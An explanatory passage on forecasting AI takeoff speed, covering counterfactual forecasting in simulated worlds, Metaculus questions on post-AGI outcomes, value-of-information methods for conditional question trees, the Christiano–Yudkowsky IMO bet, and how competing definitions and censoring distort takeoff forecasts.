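The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study with academic coauthors, hopes the survey will show whose predictions to trust. In 2030 it can score the forecasts for one scenario, but forecasts for different scenarios overlap so much that the scores may not reveal much. Economists' median 10th and 90th percentiles for growth were 1.2% and 5.5% under rapid progress, compared with 1.0% and 4.0% overall.

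### Worlds that can be run twice

A counterfactual forecast is a claim about what would have happened if circumstances had been different. Intelligence analysts make such claims whenever they review a failure and conclude that another method would have prevented it. In a simulation, researchers can observe what happens both with and without a change. IARPA, which sponsored the forecasting tournament that the Good Judgment Project entered, used this in its program *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*.

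IARPA found no earlier systematic research on how to get better at answering counterfactual questions. It ran a program in which hundreds of people predicted outcomes in complex simulations, where the organizers could check the answers. IARPA reports that the program helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly, but its summary gives no accuracy figures, so it is hard to know how much the program helped.

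The US defense research agency DARPA tried something similar with social science. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes how DARPA's Ground Truth project built four simulated societies with hidden causes and had teams study them. Researchers can then compare a team's conclusions with the society's actual rules, which they can never do for a real society.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) provides more detailed results, using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, discover technologies and fight wars. Forecasters read a report on the state of a game at turn 60, then predict outcomes such as how many cities a civilization will have at turn 240. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, let the altered game continue, and score forecasts about the change against what happens.

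In pilot tests, researchers switched a civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. Being told about the change seemed to help all nine AI models slightly, with average gains of 0.013 to 0.062 on the researchers' measure. The researchers also tested whether conditional wording alone affected the answers of one model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its Brier score was 0.165 when the wording was conditional but nothing in the game had changed, almost the same as its usual 0.169, and 0.360 when the government had actually changed.

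Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model responded to the change itself, not just to the phrasing. But answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25, which is better than 0.360, so the result is no evidence that the model could predict what a republic would do. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations, not a full benchmark. Their test on people was even smaller, with ten participants answering 24 questions without interventions. The participants' average forecast did about as well as spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

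Each question also resolves on a single run of the game, so luck affects the scores. Lee and colleagues suggest running the same world many times with different random events, then comparing the forecast with how often each outcome occurs. A 70% forecast could then be checked directly, which is impossible for a real takeoff.

The same setup could test whether forecasters can tell association from causation. Researchers could measure how quickly later technologies followed in games where a key technology happened to come late, and in copies of the same game where they delayed it on purpose. Forecasters would give a probability for each case and get a separate score for each. The scores might show which forecasters confuse the two questions, but the outcomes would depend on Freeciv's rules, so they wouldn't be evidence about AI takeoff.

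It is uncertain whether skill at the game carries over to real forecasting. Across 30 AI models, scores in Freeciv had a correlation of 0.43 with scores on a benchmark of real-world questions, which is encouraging but far from perfect. That correlation also comes from questions without interventions.

### What Metaculus has asked about the world after AGI

Besides conditional pairs, Metaculus has questions where forecasters give a distribution over the value some quantity will have after a condition is met. In one series, they predict what the world will be like five years after AGI.

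Few people take part in this series. In 2026, Metaculus had about 1,900 forecasters on the question of when the first general AI system would be announced, but only 35 on world economic growth five years after AGI, 28 on US employment and 14 on deaths from infectious disease. The 35 forecasters expected growth of about 7.4% a year. The question on human extinction had more forecasters, 168, who gave it a 1% chance.

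Nobody can check how accurate these forecasts are until five years after AGI arrives, which would be late 2035 if it arrived at Metaculus's median date of November 2030. The questions also cover only worlds with AGI, so they don't show how much difference forecasters think AGI would make. That would require a forecast for the same date in a world without AGI.

### Existential risk by arrival date

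The Metaculus question closest to the claim about later AI dates from 2022 and is about whether AGI would be more or less dangerous if it came later. It divides the years from 2022 to 2099 into five periods, and forecasters estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives in each.

The question grew out of a discussion that Eli Lifland had started a few weeks earlier. In *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022), he wrote that he knew of no survey that had asked how AI risk varies with timelines. His own estimates fell slowly as AGI came later:

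| AGI arrives | Probability of arrival then | Risk of catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Multiplying each risk by the probability of arrival and adding the results gives 50.45%, which Lifland noted agreed with his earlier overall guess of about 50%. His forecast passes this coherence check but would be hard to score. One reader asked which definition of AGI he was using, and nobody in the thread answered.

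The 104 forecasters on a Metaculus question expected a steeper decline. In October 2025, they put the risk at 53% if AGI arrived between October 2022 and the end of 2024, 40% if between 2025 and 2029, and 29% if in the 2030s.

AGI didn't arrive by the end of 2024, so nobody can ever score the 53% forecast. In November 2025, Metaculus still listed that period as unresolved. At most one of the remaining forecasts can be scored, and if the catastrophe kills everyone, nobody will be left to score it. Forecasters who care only about their score therefore have an incentive to answer close to 0%, whatever they believe.

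The decline from 40% to 29% is compatible with opposite views of takeoff, so it doesn't show that forecasters expect slower takeoffs if AI comes later. The next table illustrates this with invented risks for forecasters A and B from the scoring example. A thought later AI would take off faster, and B thought it would take off more slowly.

| Forecaster | AGI arrives | Chance of fast takeoff | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Overall risk |
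|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2025–2029 | 30% | 75% | 25% | 40% |
| A | 2030s | 70% | 35% | 15% | 29% |
| B | 2025–2029 | 60% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| B | 2030s | 30% | 50% | 20% | 29% |

Forecaster A thinks that a fast takeoff becomes much more likely in the 2030s, but that the extra years of safety work more than offset the added risk. Forecaster B thinks the risk falls mostly because takeoff is slower. Both would give exactly the numbers on Metaculus.

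Lifland thought longer timelines would help by giving researchers more time for technical work, but he wasn't sure how much, because under some assumptions they might also mean "less time with strong systems". That possibility is a version of the claim that later AI takes off faster. His estimates don't separate this effect from everything else that affects risk, so nobody can tell how much weight he gave it.

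### What nobody asked about takeoff speed

None of these studies asked forecasters how long takeoff would last if AI came early and how long it would last if AI came late.

Karger and colleagues came close to asking about speed, but their scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030, not when it reached a starting level or how fast it improved afterwards. A panel might call the outcome "rapid" whether AGI arrived in 2027 and improved gradually or arrived in late 2030 and improved enormously within weeks.

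Metaculus has the two parts of the missing question, arrival date as the condition and takeoff length as the outcome, on separate pages. On one, forecasters estimate risk for each arrival period. On the other, which casens wrote in 2021, they estimate how many months will pass between a weak form of AGI and superintelligence, but they give one forecast for all arrival dates. Combining those forecasts with Metaculus's forecast of when AGI will arrive wouldn't show whether forecasters expect late arrival to go with a fast takeoff.

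None of the studies asked whether deliberately delaying AI would change the speed of takeoff. The policy questions in Karger and colleagues' survey show one way to ask this. Forecasters could estimate the effect of a specific delay, ignoring the circumstances that would lead a government to impose it, and separately forecast takeoff speed in worlds where AI happens to arrive late.

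## Using question trees to find early evidence

Even a well-designed forecast of takeoff speed might not be scorable for decades, but a government deciding whether to pause AI needs evidence before then. It can look for that evidence in nearer-term events, which scenario planners call indicators or signposts.

Planners often choose signposts without giving them probabilities. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021; first published in 2020) proposed adding these by attaching a cluster of forecast questions to each scenario. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) uses COVID-19 as an example. In one scenario, the virus is soon under control and life returns to normal. In another, it lasts for years and undoes globalization. No president can prepare for every such scenario, but forecasts about the next few months can show which one is becoming more likely.

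*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes how Foretell, a crowd forecasting site, linked forecasts of near-term trends to scenarios that matter for policy. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which grew out of Foretell, breaks a big issue into "drivers" and then into "signals", the measurable events that people forecast. Managers, analysts and other experts judge how the forecasts fit together. A question tree also puts conditional probabilities on the links between near and distant questions, so forecasters can calculate which indicators matter most.

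### Measuring how much an answer would help

The value of information is how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change their forecast on another. The Forecasting Research Institute used it to rank indicators of AI risk, and McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, give the formula. If U is the distant outcome and c is the indicator, then

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U))

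D measures how far a forecast moves from an old probability q to a new one p:

D(p, q) = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between an updated forecast p and the original forecast q is zero if the forecast doesn't move. Otherwise, it is the gain in logarithmic score that someone who believes p expects from reporting p instead of q. The value of information is therefore how much a forecaster expects their score on the distant question to improve if they learn the answer to the nearer one.

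The most useful thing to learn would be the outcome itself, which would bring the expected score up to zero. The value of that is

−P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

McCaslin and colleagues divide the value of information by this maximum to get the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the forecaster expects the indicator to remove.

Suppose a forecaster gives a fast takeoff a probability of 40%, so the maximum is 0.673. The table compares two invented indicators.

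| Indicator | Chance it occurs | Fast takeoff if it occurs | Fast takeoff if it doesn't | Value of information | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 50% | 60% | 20% | 0.086 | 13% |
| Dramatic | 1% | 95% | 39.4% | 0.007 | 1% |

The dramatic indicator would almost settle the question if it occurred, but the forecaster gives it a 1% chance, and its absence would barely change the forecast.

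A rare indicator can still score well if the outcome rarely happens without it. One superforecaster in the institute's study put the probability of AI-caused extinction at 0.1% and the probability of a certain warning sign at 0.5%. If the sign occurred, their probability of extinction would rise to 10%. Worlds with the sign therefore accounted for half of their total risk (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005), so the sign scored 25% of the maximum despite being improbable.

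The formula doesn't account for when the answer becomes known. For example, the most informative indicator of a fast takeoff might be what happens in its first month, when it would be too late to prepare.

### Interviewing experts to find indicators

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues looked for indicators of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as the population falling below 5,000. They interviewed 3 superforecasters and 21 experts for about an hour each. Most of the experts were very concerned about AI risk.

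Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then described an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030 and would raise their estimate a lot. Most then did the same for two later dates, typically around 2050 and 2070. The interviews produced 75 questions. For example, one expert worried that AI would shut many people out of some important part of life. The researchers turned this into a question with several ways to resolve as "yes" by 2030, such as AI systems freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for a year or keeping 5% of its voting-age citizens out of a national election.

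Eight superforecasters first rated each question in about a minute, and the researchers used these ratings to help choose which questions to examine further. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each chosen question. This produced careful ratings for 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The table shows some of the results.

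| Event | Source | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI shuts many people out of their money, elections or other basic services by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
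| Robot soccer players reach their organizers' ultimate goal before 2050 | Forecasting sites | 0.02% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the average interview question was nine times as informative as the average popular one (p = .025). Among those resolving later, it was eleven times as informative, but there were so few questions that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .10).

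Even with this ninefold advantage, the average interview question for 2030 would remove only about 1.2% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction. For the eleven concerned experts who also rated some of the questions, the figure was 0.6% for 2030 and 5.9% for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070. The experts thus expected the most useful answers to come late, which is discouraging for anyone who wants early evidence.

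The same event could also move experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk in opposite directions. The experts' most informative question was whether aligned AGI would exist by 2070. If it didn't, their estimates would rise by about half on average. The superforecasters' estimates would fall by about a fifth, perhaps because they would take this as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all.

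Forecasters can't add up the values of several indicators, because the indicators may overlap. Seven of the superforecasters therefore considered all sixteen combinations of answers to four top-rated questions. Their average risk estimate would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four warning signs occurred, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did.

### How reliable the ratings are

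The ratings are people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and nobody has yet checked them against how people actually change their minds when the events happen. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve. The institute has also tried the method on baseball games, which resolve much sooner.

With only eight raters, one person can have a large effect. The superforecaster who gave the warning sign 25% of the maximum was rating the question about AI shutting people out of basic services, on which the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that rating, the average for the 2030 interview questions would fall from 1.2% to about 0.8%, or from nine times the average for popular questions to about six times.

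The superforecasters' ratings of the 2030 questions also changed a lot. Their quick ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with the careful ratings they gave two months later. For questions about later years, the correlation was 0.99, perhaps because one person gave the same question an extreme rating both times. The careful ratings are probably better, because the quick ones took a minute each and one question had an incomplete definition at that stage. But if a little more thought can change the order of the questions, adding ten more raters probably could too.

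The comparison with popular questions gave the interviews an advantage. People usually write questions for forecasting sites because the answers interest them, not because the answers predict something else, and for this reason McCaslin and colleagues say their result should not be surprising. Most of the interview questions had also passed a screening for how informative they were, while the researchers chose the popular questions mainly for their popularity. The researchers picked two interview questions at random from the half that did worst in the screening. One scored 0.26%, about as well as the best popular questions, but the other scored 0.02%, lower than seven of the ten popular questions. A fairer test would compare the interviews with a cheaper way of looking for indicators, such as paying users of a forecasting site to suggest them.

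The method takes a lot of work. It required interviews, a team of question writers, and hours of forecasting from each participant. Experts were willing to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and perhaps using language models for some of the work.

More raters may come from the public. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites anyone to forecast the extinction question, four of the best indicators, and four conditional pairs that link the indicators to that question.

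### Indicators for people who disagree

People who disagree about a distant outcome may want to know which earlier events would narrow their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute studied this in a separate project on the roots of disagreement about AI risk. It had skeptical forecasters and concerned experts work together to find the questions behind their dispute. All eight superforecasters from the conditional trees study took part.

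In both studies, the skeptics learned more from questions about concrete harm, while the concerned participants tended to learn more from questions about advanced capabilities or alignment. McCaslin and colleagues suggest this may reflect different views of how hard alignment is. Many of the skeptics saw alignment as an ordinary technical problem that people will probably solve when they need to, so a lack of progress today wouldn't worry them much.

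A measure called the value of discrimination compares how much two people disagree now with how much they expect to disagree once they know the answer to a question. It is negative when they expect to disagree more. For example, forecasters A and B from the scoring example disagree about whether late AI makes a fast takeoff more or less likely. If both give late AI a probability of 60%, A's overall probability of a fast takeoff is 54% and B's is 42%, a gap of 12 points. If AI then arrives late, A will say 70% and B 30%, a gap of 40 points. If it arrives early, A will say 30% and B 60%, a gap of 30 points. Since learning the date increases their disagreement either way, they need an indicator of why AI is late or early.

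*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* suggests drawing a separate tree for each person, because people may divide up the world differently. One person may think two questions are nearly the same, while another thinks both are crucial. People could then put probabilities on each other's trees and see where they disagree.

The post measures the importance of an indicator by its mutual information with the outcome. This compares the probability of each combination of answers with what it would be if the two questions were unrelated:

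I = the sum, over all four combinations, of P(both) × ln(P(both) / (P(outcome) × P(indicator)))

In this formula, "outcome" and "indicator" stand for the yes-or-no answers in each combination. If someone's forecasts are coherent, mutual information equals the value of information.

People use the two differently. The post deliberately accepts incoherent forecasts, on the grounds that an indicator must be informative if thinking about it changes someone's mind.

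But an expert may change their mind for reasons unrelated to the indicator's answer. The expert in Molly's example, who moved from 10% to 13%, might have said 13% whether or not the indicator occurs. The formula would then give an irrelevant indicator 1.4% of the maximum, more than the average interview question for 2030. McCaslin and colleagues avoided this by asking for P(U), P(c) and P(U given c) and calculating P(U given not c) from them.

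### Language models that write questions

AI may be able to do some of the work of writing indicators. At a small tournament in 2023, half the participants and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 wrote indicators for hard questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half rated the indicators without knowing which ones the model had written. According to the same post, the model's indicators scored higher on average than the participants' did.

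FutureSearch ran a much larger test. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read news articles and company forecasts, search the web and propose questions. Other agents added resolution criteria and rejected questions that seemed trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve. About 14,000 drafts yielded 1,499 questions, all due to resolve by the end of 2025.

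AI agents then resolved the questions in January 2026. A human expert checked 100 of them and found three that could not be resolved properly and four mistakes by the agents. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of all their questions were unresolvable, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Outside forecasters rated about 8% of a sample as flawed and another 17% as trivial or uninteresting.

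The agents had trouble with databases that require filling in a search form, and with showing that an obscure event had not happened. Both could be a problem for AI indicators. If nobody reports that a company has automated its research, the company may not have done so, or it may be keeping quiet.

Bosse and colleagues also tested whether smaller questions improve forecasts of bigger ones. For 500 of their questions, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions, and a model researched and forecast each of them. Adding this material improved the final Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. The improvement appeared in 94.4% of random resamples of the results.

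Unlike the conditional trees study, this experiment checked forecasts against real outcomes. But the forecasts with subquestions also drew on additional research done two days later, which may explain some of the gain. All the questions resolved within about three months, so the result has the same limits as the Good Judgment Project's experiment. Bosse and colleagues consider conditional questions a promising next step.

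### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet

In November 2021, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for an indicator for their long-running dispute about takeoff. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy visibly before it became superhuman, while Yudkowsky expected a more sudden jump.

Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. One was that the world economy would double within a four-year period before AI ends the world. Christiano was happy to bet on that, but Yudkowsky could win only once the end was less than four years away. Another was that someone would spend $10 trillion on training a single AI model, but Christiano didn't expect that before the most dangerous period either. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

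Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Christiano (2022) reports in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025, and that Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. At 16%, a gold medal would favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, while the lack of one would favor Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1.

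Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard", or abrupt, takeoff from 30% to 50%. For his forecasts to be coherent, not seeing one would have to lower it to about 28%. The value of information comes to 1.3% of the maximum, about the same as for the average interview question for 2030.

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reports that Google's system got the same score on the same five problems. In the discussion of a Manifold market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said that much of the confusion about the bet's terms was over whether the deadline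 was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. The market resolved "yes", and Christiano agreed.

The result did little to settle the dispute about takeoff. Christiano had warned that it wouldn't, partly because few people had invested in AI that proves theorems. Rapid progress in a neglected field is compatible with his view that progress is smooth in crowded ones. He also thought it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much about who was right, since neither he nor his opponent had studied the question carefully. After the gold medals, one reader of his post had lost track of which views had led to the disagreement.

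The mix of problems happened to make the result even less informative. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. On this view, the medals mostly showed that AI had become more reliable.

The results far exceeded expectations from 2021, though. That year, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's model had predicted that AI would score only 30% on MATH, an easier test, by July 2025. Most of the surprise came before the bet resolved, as each new model did better than the last. A forecaster who follows an indicator closely should update along the way and may learn little from the final result.

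Christiano had planned to treat an AI gold medal as evidence against a takeoff driven by the smooth scaling of machine learning. But the medals came from language models whose predecessors had already come close, which fits gradual progress fairly well. An indicator that could distinguish his view from Yudkowsky's would have needed to measure how suddenly AI improved, for example by the largest jump in score between successive models, and not just whether it reached gold by a certain date.

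## Defining when a takeoff starts, when it ends and how fast it is

Most definitions of takeoff speed measure the time between two milestones, while one compares growth rates. The same events can count as a fast takeoff under one definition and a slow one under another.

The word "slow" has several meanings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days, according to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*. Others call a takeoff slow if AI improves smoothly. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that a smooth takeoff could take less time than an abrupt one.

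### Christiano's test of economic growth

Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today. Anyone can apply this test using published statistics, but only after the year has ended, and statisticians often revise their first estimates.

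The test works only if the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Unless the economy has recently shrunk, it has grown at least as much over the past four years as over the past one, so even in a sudden explosion, a four-year doubling is complete no later than a one-year doubling.

AI Impacts looked for precedents under this stricter reading, comparing each doubling with earlier ones that took up to four times as long. It found one clear case of a "fast" takeoff, between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years before it had ever doubled in 4,000 years. Another probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify. Estimates of output in 10,000 BC are very rough, so these precedents are weak evidence about AI.

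Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) turned the test into a forecast question, and forecasters gave a 57% chance that the four-year doubling will come first. Kiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked whether a four-year doubling will happen at all before 2050, and forecasters gave this only a 43% chance. A four-year doubling can't come first if it never happens, so the two forecasts conflict if both questions cover the period to 2050 and count a world without such a doubling as "no". They could be compatible if forecasters assume the first question would be void in such a world.

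A small difference in growth can also change whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually for years and hardly affect GDP until it was about to transform the economy. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI and people can replace each other. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100 units to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years before the total reached 200, AI produced about one unit and the total was about 101. The economy therefore almost doubled in those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling and make the takeoff slow.

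If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling comes sooner, when AI output rises from 50 units to 200 and total output from 150 to 300. Total output rose by only about half over the previous four years, so takeoff is fast.

Christiano originally gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance. In this reply he raised it to 40 or 50%, nearly all of it in worlds close to the boundary. He also thought that some plausible measures of output would probably show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how they value AI research compared with other mental work. Two statisticians could then resolve the question differently without either making a mistake.

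The test could also give a misleading answer after a disaster. If a war halved world output and the economy recovered within four years, the question would resolve as a slow takeoff even if AI played no part in the recovery.

### Kokotajlo's objection to GDP

Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth is a poor measure of what matters. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that point and faster growth, but the advances responsible for each may differ, as may the delays before they take effect. An AI might be able to defeat its opponents years before businesses use AI widely enough to change world GDP.

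Kokotajlo's historical comparison is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't speed up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy, since other cases might fit AI better.

He also describes two scenarios in which his concept of takeoff speed gives a different result from Christiano's. In one, AI improves gradually and everyone can see it coming, but new products take years to spread. Economic growth then jumps from 3% a year to 300%. In the other, a government takes over the country's main computing centers and quickly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralize its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy at once, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

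Christiano wasn't convinced and still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, according to Kokotajlo's later comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could deploy them in the months or years before much better versions exist. A commenter offered evidence for a longer delay, noting that technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo required costly reorganization, which can reduce output at first.

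Forecasters are unsure about the delay too. In late 2025, the median Metaculus forecast was 3.4 years between AGI and the first year in which world GDP is 25% higher than in every earlier year. The middle half of the distribution ran from 1.6 years before AGI to 13.7 years after it.

Kokotajlo is probably right that GDP can miss a dangerous takeoff. But his alternative depends on factors like how many warning signs there are, how well people understand the risks, and how many AI projects are competing. He admits that it lacks precise resolution criteria, and prefers to start with what matters and make it precise later. Until someone makes it precise, a GDP question is still useful for forecasting when the economy will change, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of how fast AI improves.

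### From 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson based his milestones on the cognitive tasks that AI could readily do, weighted by their economic value in 2022. Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson focused on the period before human-level AI because disagreement about it seemed more important.

No published statistic tracks what AI *could* do. Researchers would have to sample tasks from across the economy, have AI attempt them, and have experts grade the results. That might take months, and the experts could disagree about what counts as "readily". Tasks within a job also depend on one another, so AI might do a fifth of them well in a test and still be hard to use for that fifth in an office.

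Resolvers may find it easier to measure how much businesses use AI than what AI can do, but Davidson expected the two to differ a lot. Davidson's best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100%, and about ten years to go from being used for 20% of tasks to over 95%.

Measuring the start of takeoff by how much AI is used and the end by what it is able to do could give takeoff a negative length. Suppose AI becomes able to do 20% of tasks in 2029 and all of them in 2032, but businesses don't use it for 20% until 2033. Takeoff would then start in 2033 and end in 2032, a length of minus one year.

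### From Automated Coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project usually measures takeoff from Automated Coder (AC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). An AI company's staff would be the first to know that they had an AC, and outsiders might learn of it months later. Question writers could use mass layoffs of programmers as a sign of an AC, but a company might keep programmers it no longer needs or, to save money, lay off programmers it still needs.

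ASI is also hard to measure, because the threshold depends on the scale used to compare performance. The AI Futures Project defines ASI as AI that leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Suppose a median professional needs 100 hours for a task and the best person needs 10. If the gap is measured as a difference, it is 90 hours, and an ASI would have to be 180 hours faster than the best person, which is impossible. If the gap is measured as a ratio, the best person is ten times as fast as the median, and an ASI might have to be a hundred times as fast as the best person, finishing in six minutes. Resolution criteria would have to specify the scale for each kind of task, and the tests would have to measure performance far above any human's.

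In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that this takeoff would last less than a year. Davidson's similar figure of 25% doesn't mean they agreed, because Davidson's takeoff ends at human level, while Lifland's continues to superintelligence.

### From weak AGI to superintelligence

On Metaculus, casens asked how many months will pass between "weak" AGI and superintelligence. In October 2026, the median forecast was 28.1 months, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 8.45 to 117 months. The median had barely changed since July 2025, when it was 29.9 months.

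Metaculus defines weak AGI as a single AI system that can pass a list of tests. For example, the system must score at the 75th percentile on SAT math from images of the exam pages and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Outsiders can check tests this specific, but companies have little reason to train their best models on an old video game. If nobody runs the tests until long after AI could have passed them, the recorded start of takeoff will be too late and takeoff will look too short.

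The end point is much harder to observe. The AI must match the best humans of 2021 at every task, or be able to learn or invent a way to do so within seven days. This includes physical sports, though the AI may design robots to play them. An AI could therefore be better than every scientist and still fail because it can't design a robot that beats professional soccer players. The final decision rests on media and historical consensus, and journalists might announce superintelligence without checking whether the AI meets the robotics requirement.

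Changing the end point can change the forecast. In late 2025, casens's question had a median of 32.8 months, while an older question with the same start had a median of 22.4 months. The medians may differ either because the older question ended with a "superintelligent oracle" or because different people answered it.

### One takeoff on four definitions

In an imagined takeoff, world output grows by 4% in 2029, 6% in 2030, 10% in 2031, 15% in 2032 and 110% in 2033. For the three definitions that measure time, "fast" means under one year and "slow" means over three years.

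| Definition | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Not needed | Not needed | Fast: output grew 39% in four years, then more than doubled in one |
| Davidson | January 2029 | July 2032 | Slow: 3.5 years |
| AI Futures Project | January 2032 | October 2032 | Fast: 9 months |
| Metaculus | January 2028 | January 2033 | Slow: 5 years |

These events are consistent with each other. AI takes three years to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to fully automating coding, then improves very quickly once it can do the coding itself. Businesses need time to put it to use, so most of the growth comes at the end. People who predicted a fast takeoff and people who predicted a slow one could both claim to have been right.

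### How the starting milestone can reverse the claim

The choice of starting point can also affect whether takeoff appears faster or slower when AI arrives later. In this invented comparison, every milestone comes later in the second world.

| World | Weak AGI | AC | ASI | Takeoff from weak AGI | Takeoff from AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI | 2027 | 2031 | 2033 | 6 years | 2 years |
| Late AI | 2034 | 2035 | 2039 | 5 years | 4 years |

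Measured from weak AGI, the later takeoff is a year shorter. Measured from AC, it is two years longer.

This could happen if an overhang let developers in the late world get from weak AGI to AC in one year instead of four, but growth in computing power had slowed by then, so getting from AC to ASI took four years instead of two. Supporters and opponents of the claim about later AI could both cite these two worlds.

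Dating AI by the *end* of takeoff creates a different problem. Suppose all takeoffs start in 2030, with half reaching superintelligence in 2031 and the other half in 2038. If "late AI" means superintelligence after 2035, every late case is a slow takeoff, but only because slow takeoffs end later. The condition should therefore use the date when takeoff starts.

### Slow takeoffs that go missing

Even with the right start date, a question can close before the takeoff ends. This loss of data is called censoring, and it can make later takeoffs look faster than they are.

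Suppose takeoffs last either one year or eight years, with equal probability, no matter when they start. A forecasting site posts a question about how long takeoff will last and closes it in 2040.

| Takeoff starts | Fast takeoff ends | Slow takeoff ends | Which can resolve by 2040 | Average length of those that resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2031 | 2038 | Both | 4.5 years |
| 2035 | 2036 | 2043 | Only the fast one | 1 year |

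The chance of a fast takeoff is 50% for both start dates, but the slow takeoffs that began in 2035 are still going on when the question closes. Anyone who looks only at resolved cases will therefore wrongly conclude that a later start makes takeoff much faster.

Only one takeoff will happen, but this rule can still change what forecasters predict. If they know that a takeoff starting in 2035 will be scored only if it ends by 2040, their best forecast of its length is one year, even if they think eight years is just as likely. Comparing their forecasts for the two start dates would then seem to confirm that takeoffs that start later are faster.

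Question writers can fix this by asking whether the takeoff reaches its end point within a fixed time after it starts, such as three years. The question then resolves by 2033 if the takeoff starts in 2030, and by 2038 if it starts in 2035. A takeoff still going on after three years counts as "no". The correct forecast is 50% for both start dates, so the false pattern disappears.

The deadline has to leave room for the whole period. With a three-year limit and a 2040 deadline, takeoff must start by 2037. If it starts later, the organizers can extend the deadline or void the forecast, but they need to decide which in advance. They should also apply the same rule to fast and slow takeoffs. If a takeoff that starts in 2039 and ends within a year counts as "yes", while one that is unfinished in 2040 is void, the censoring comes back.

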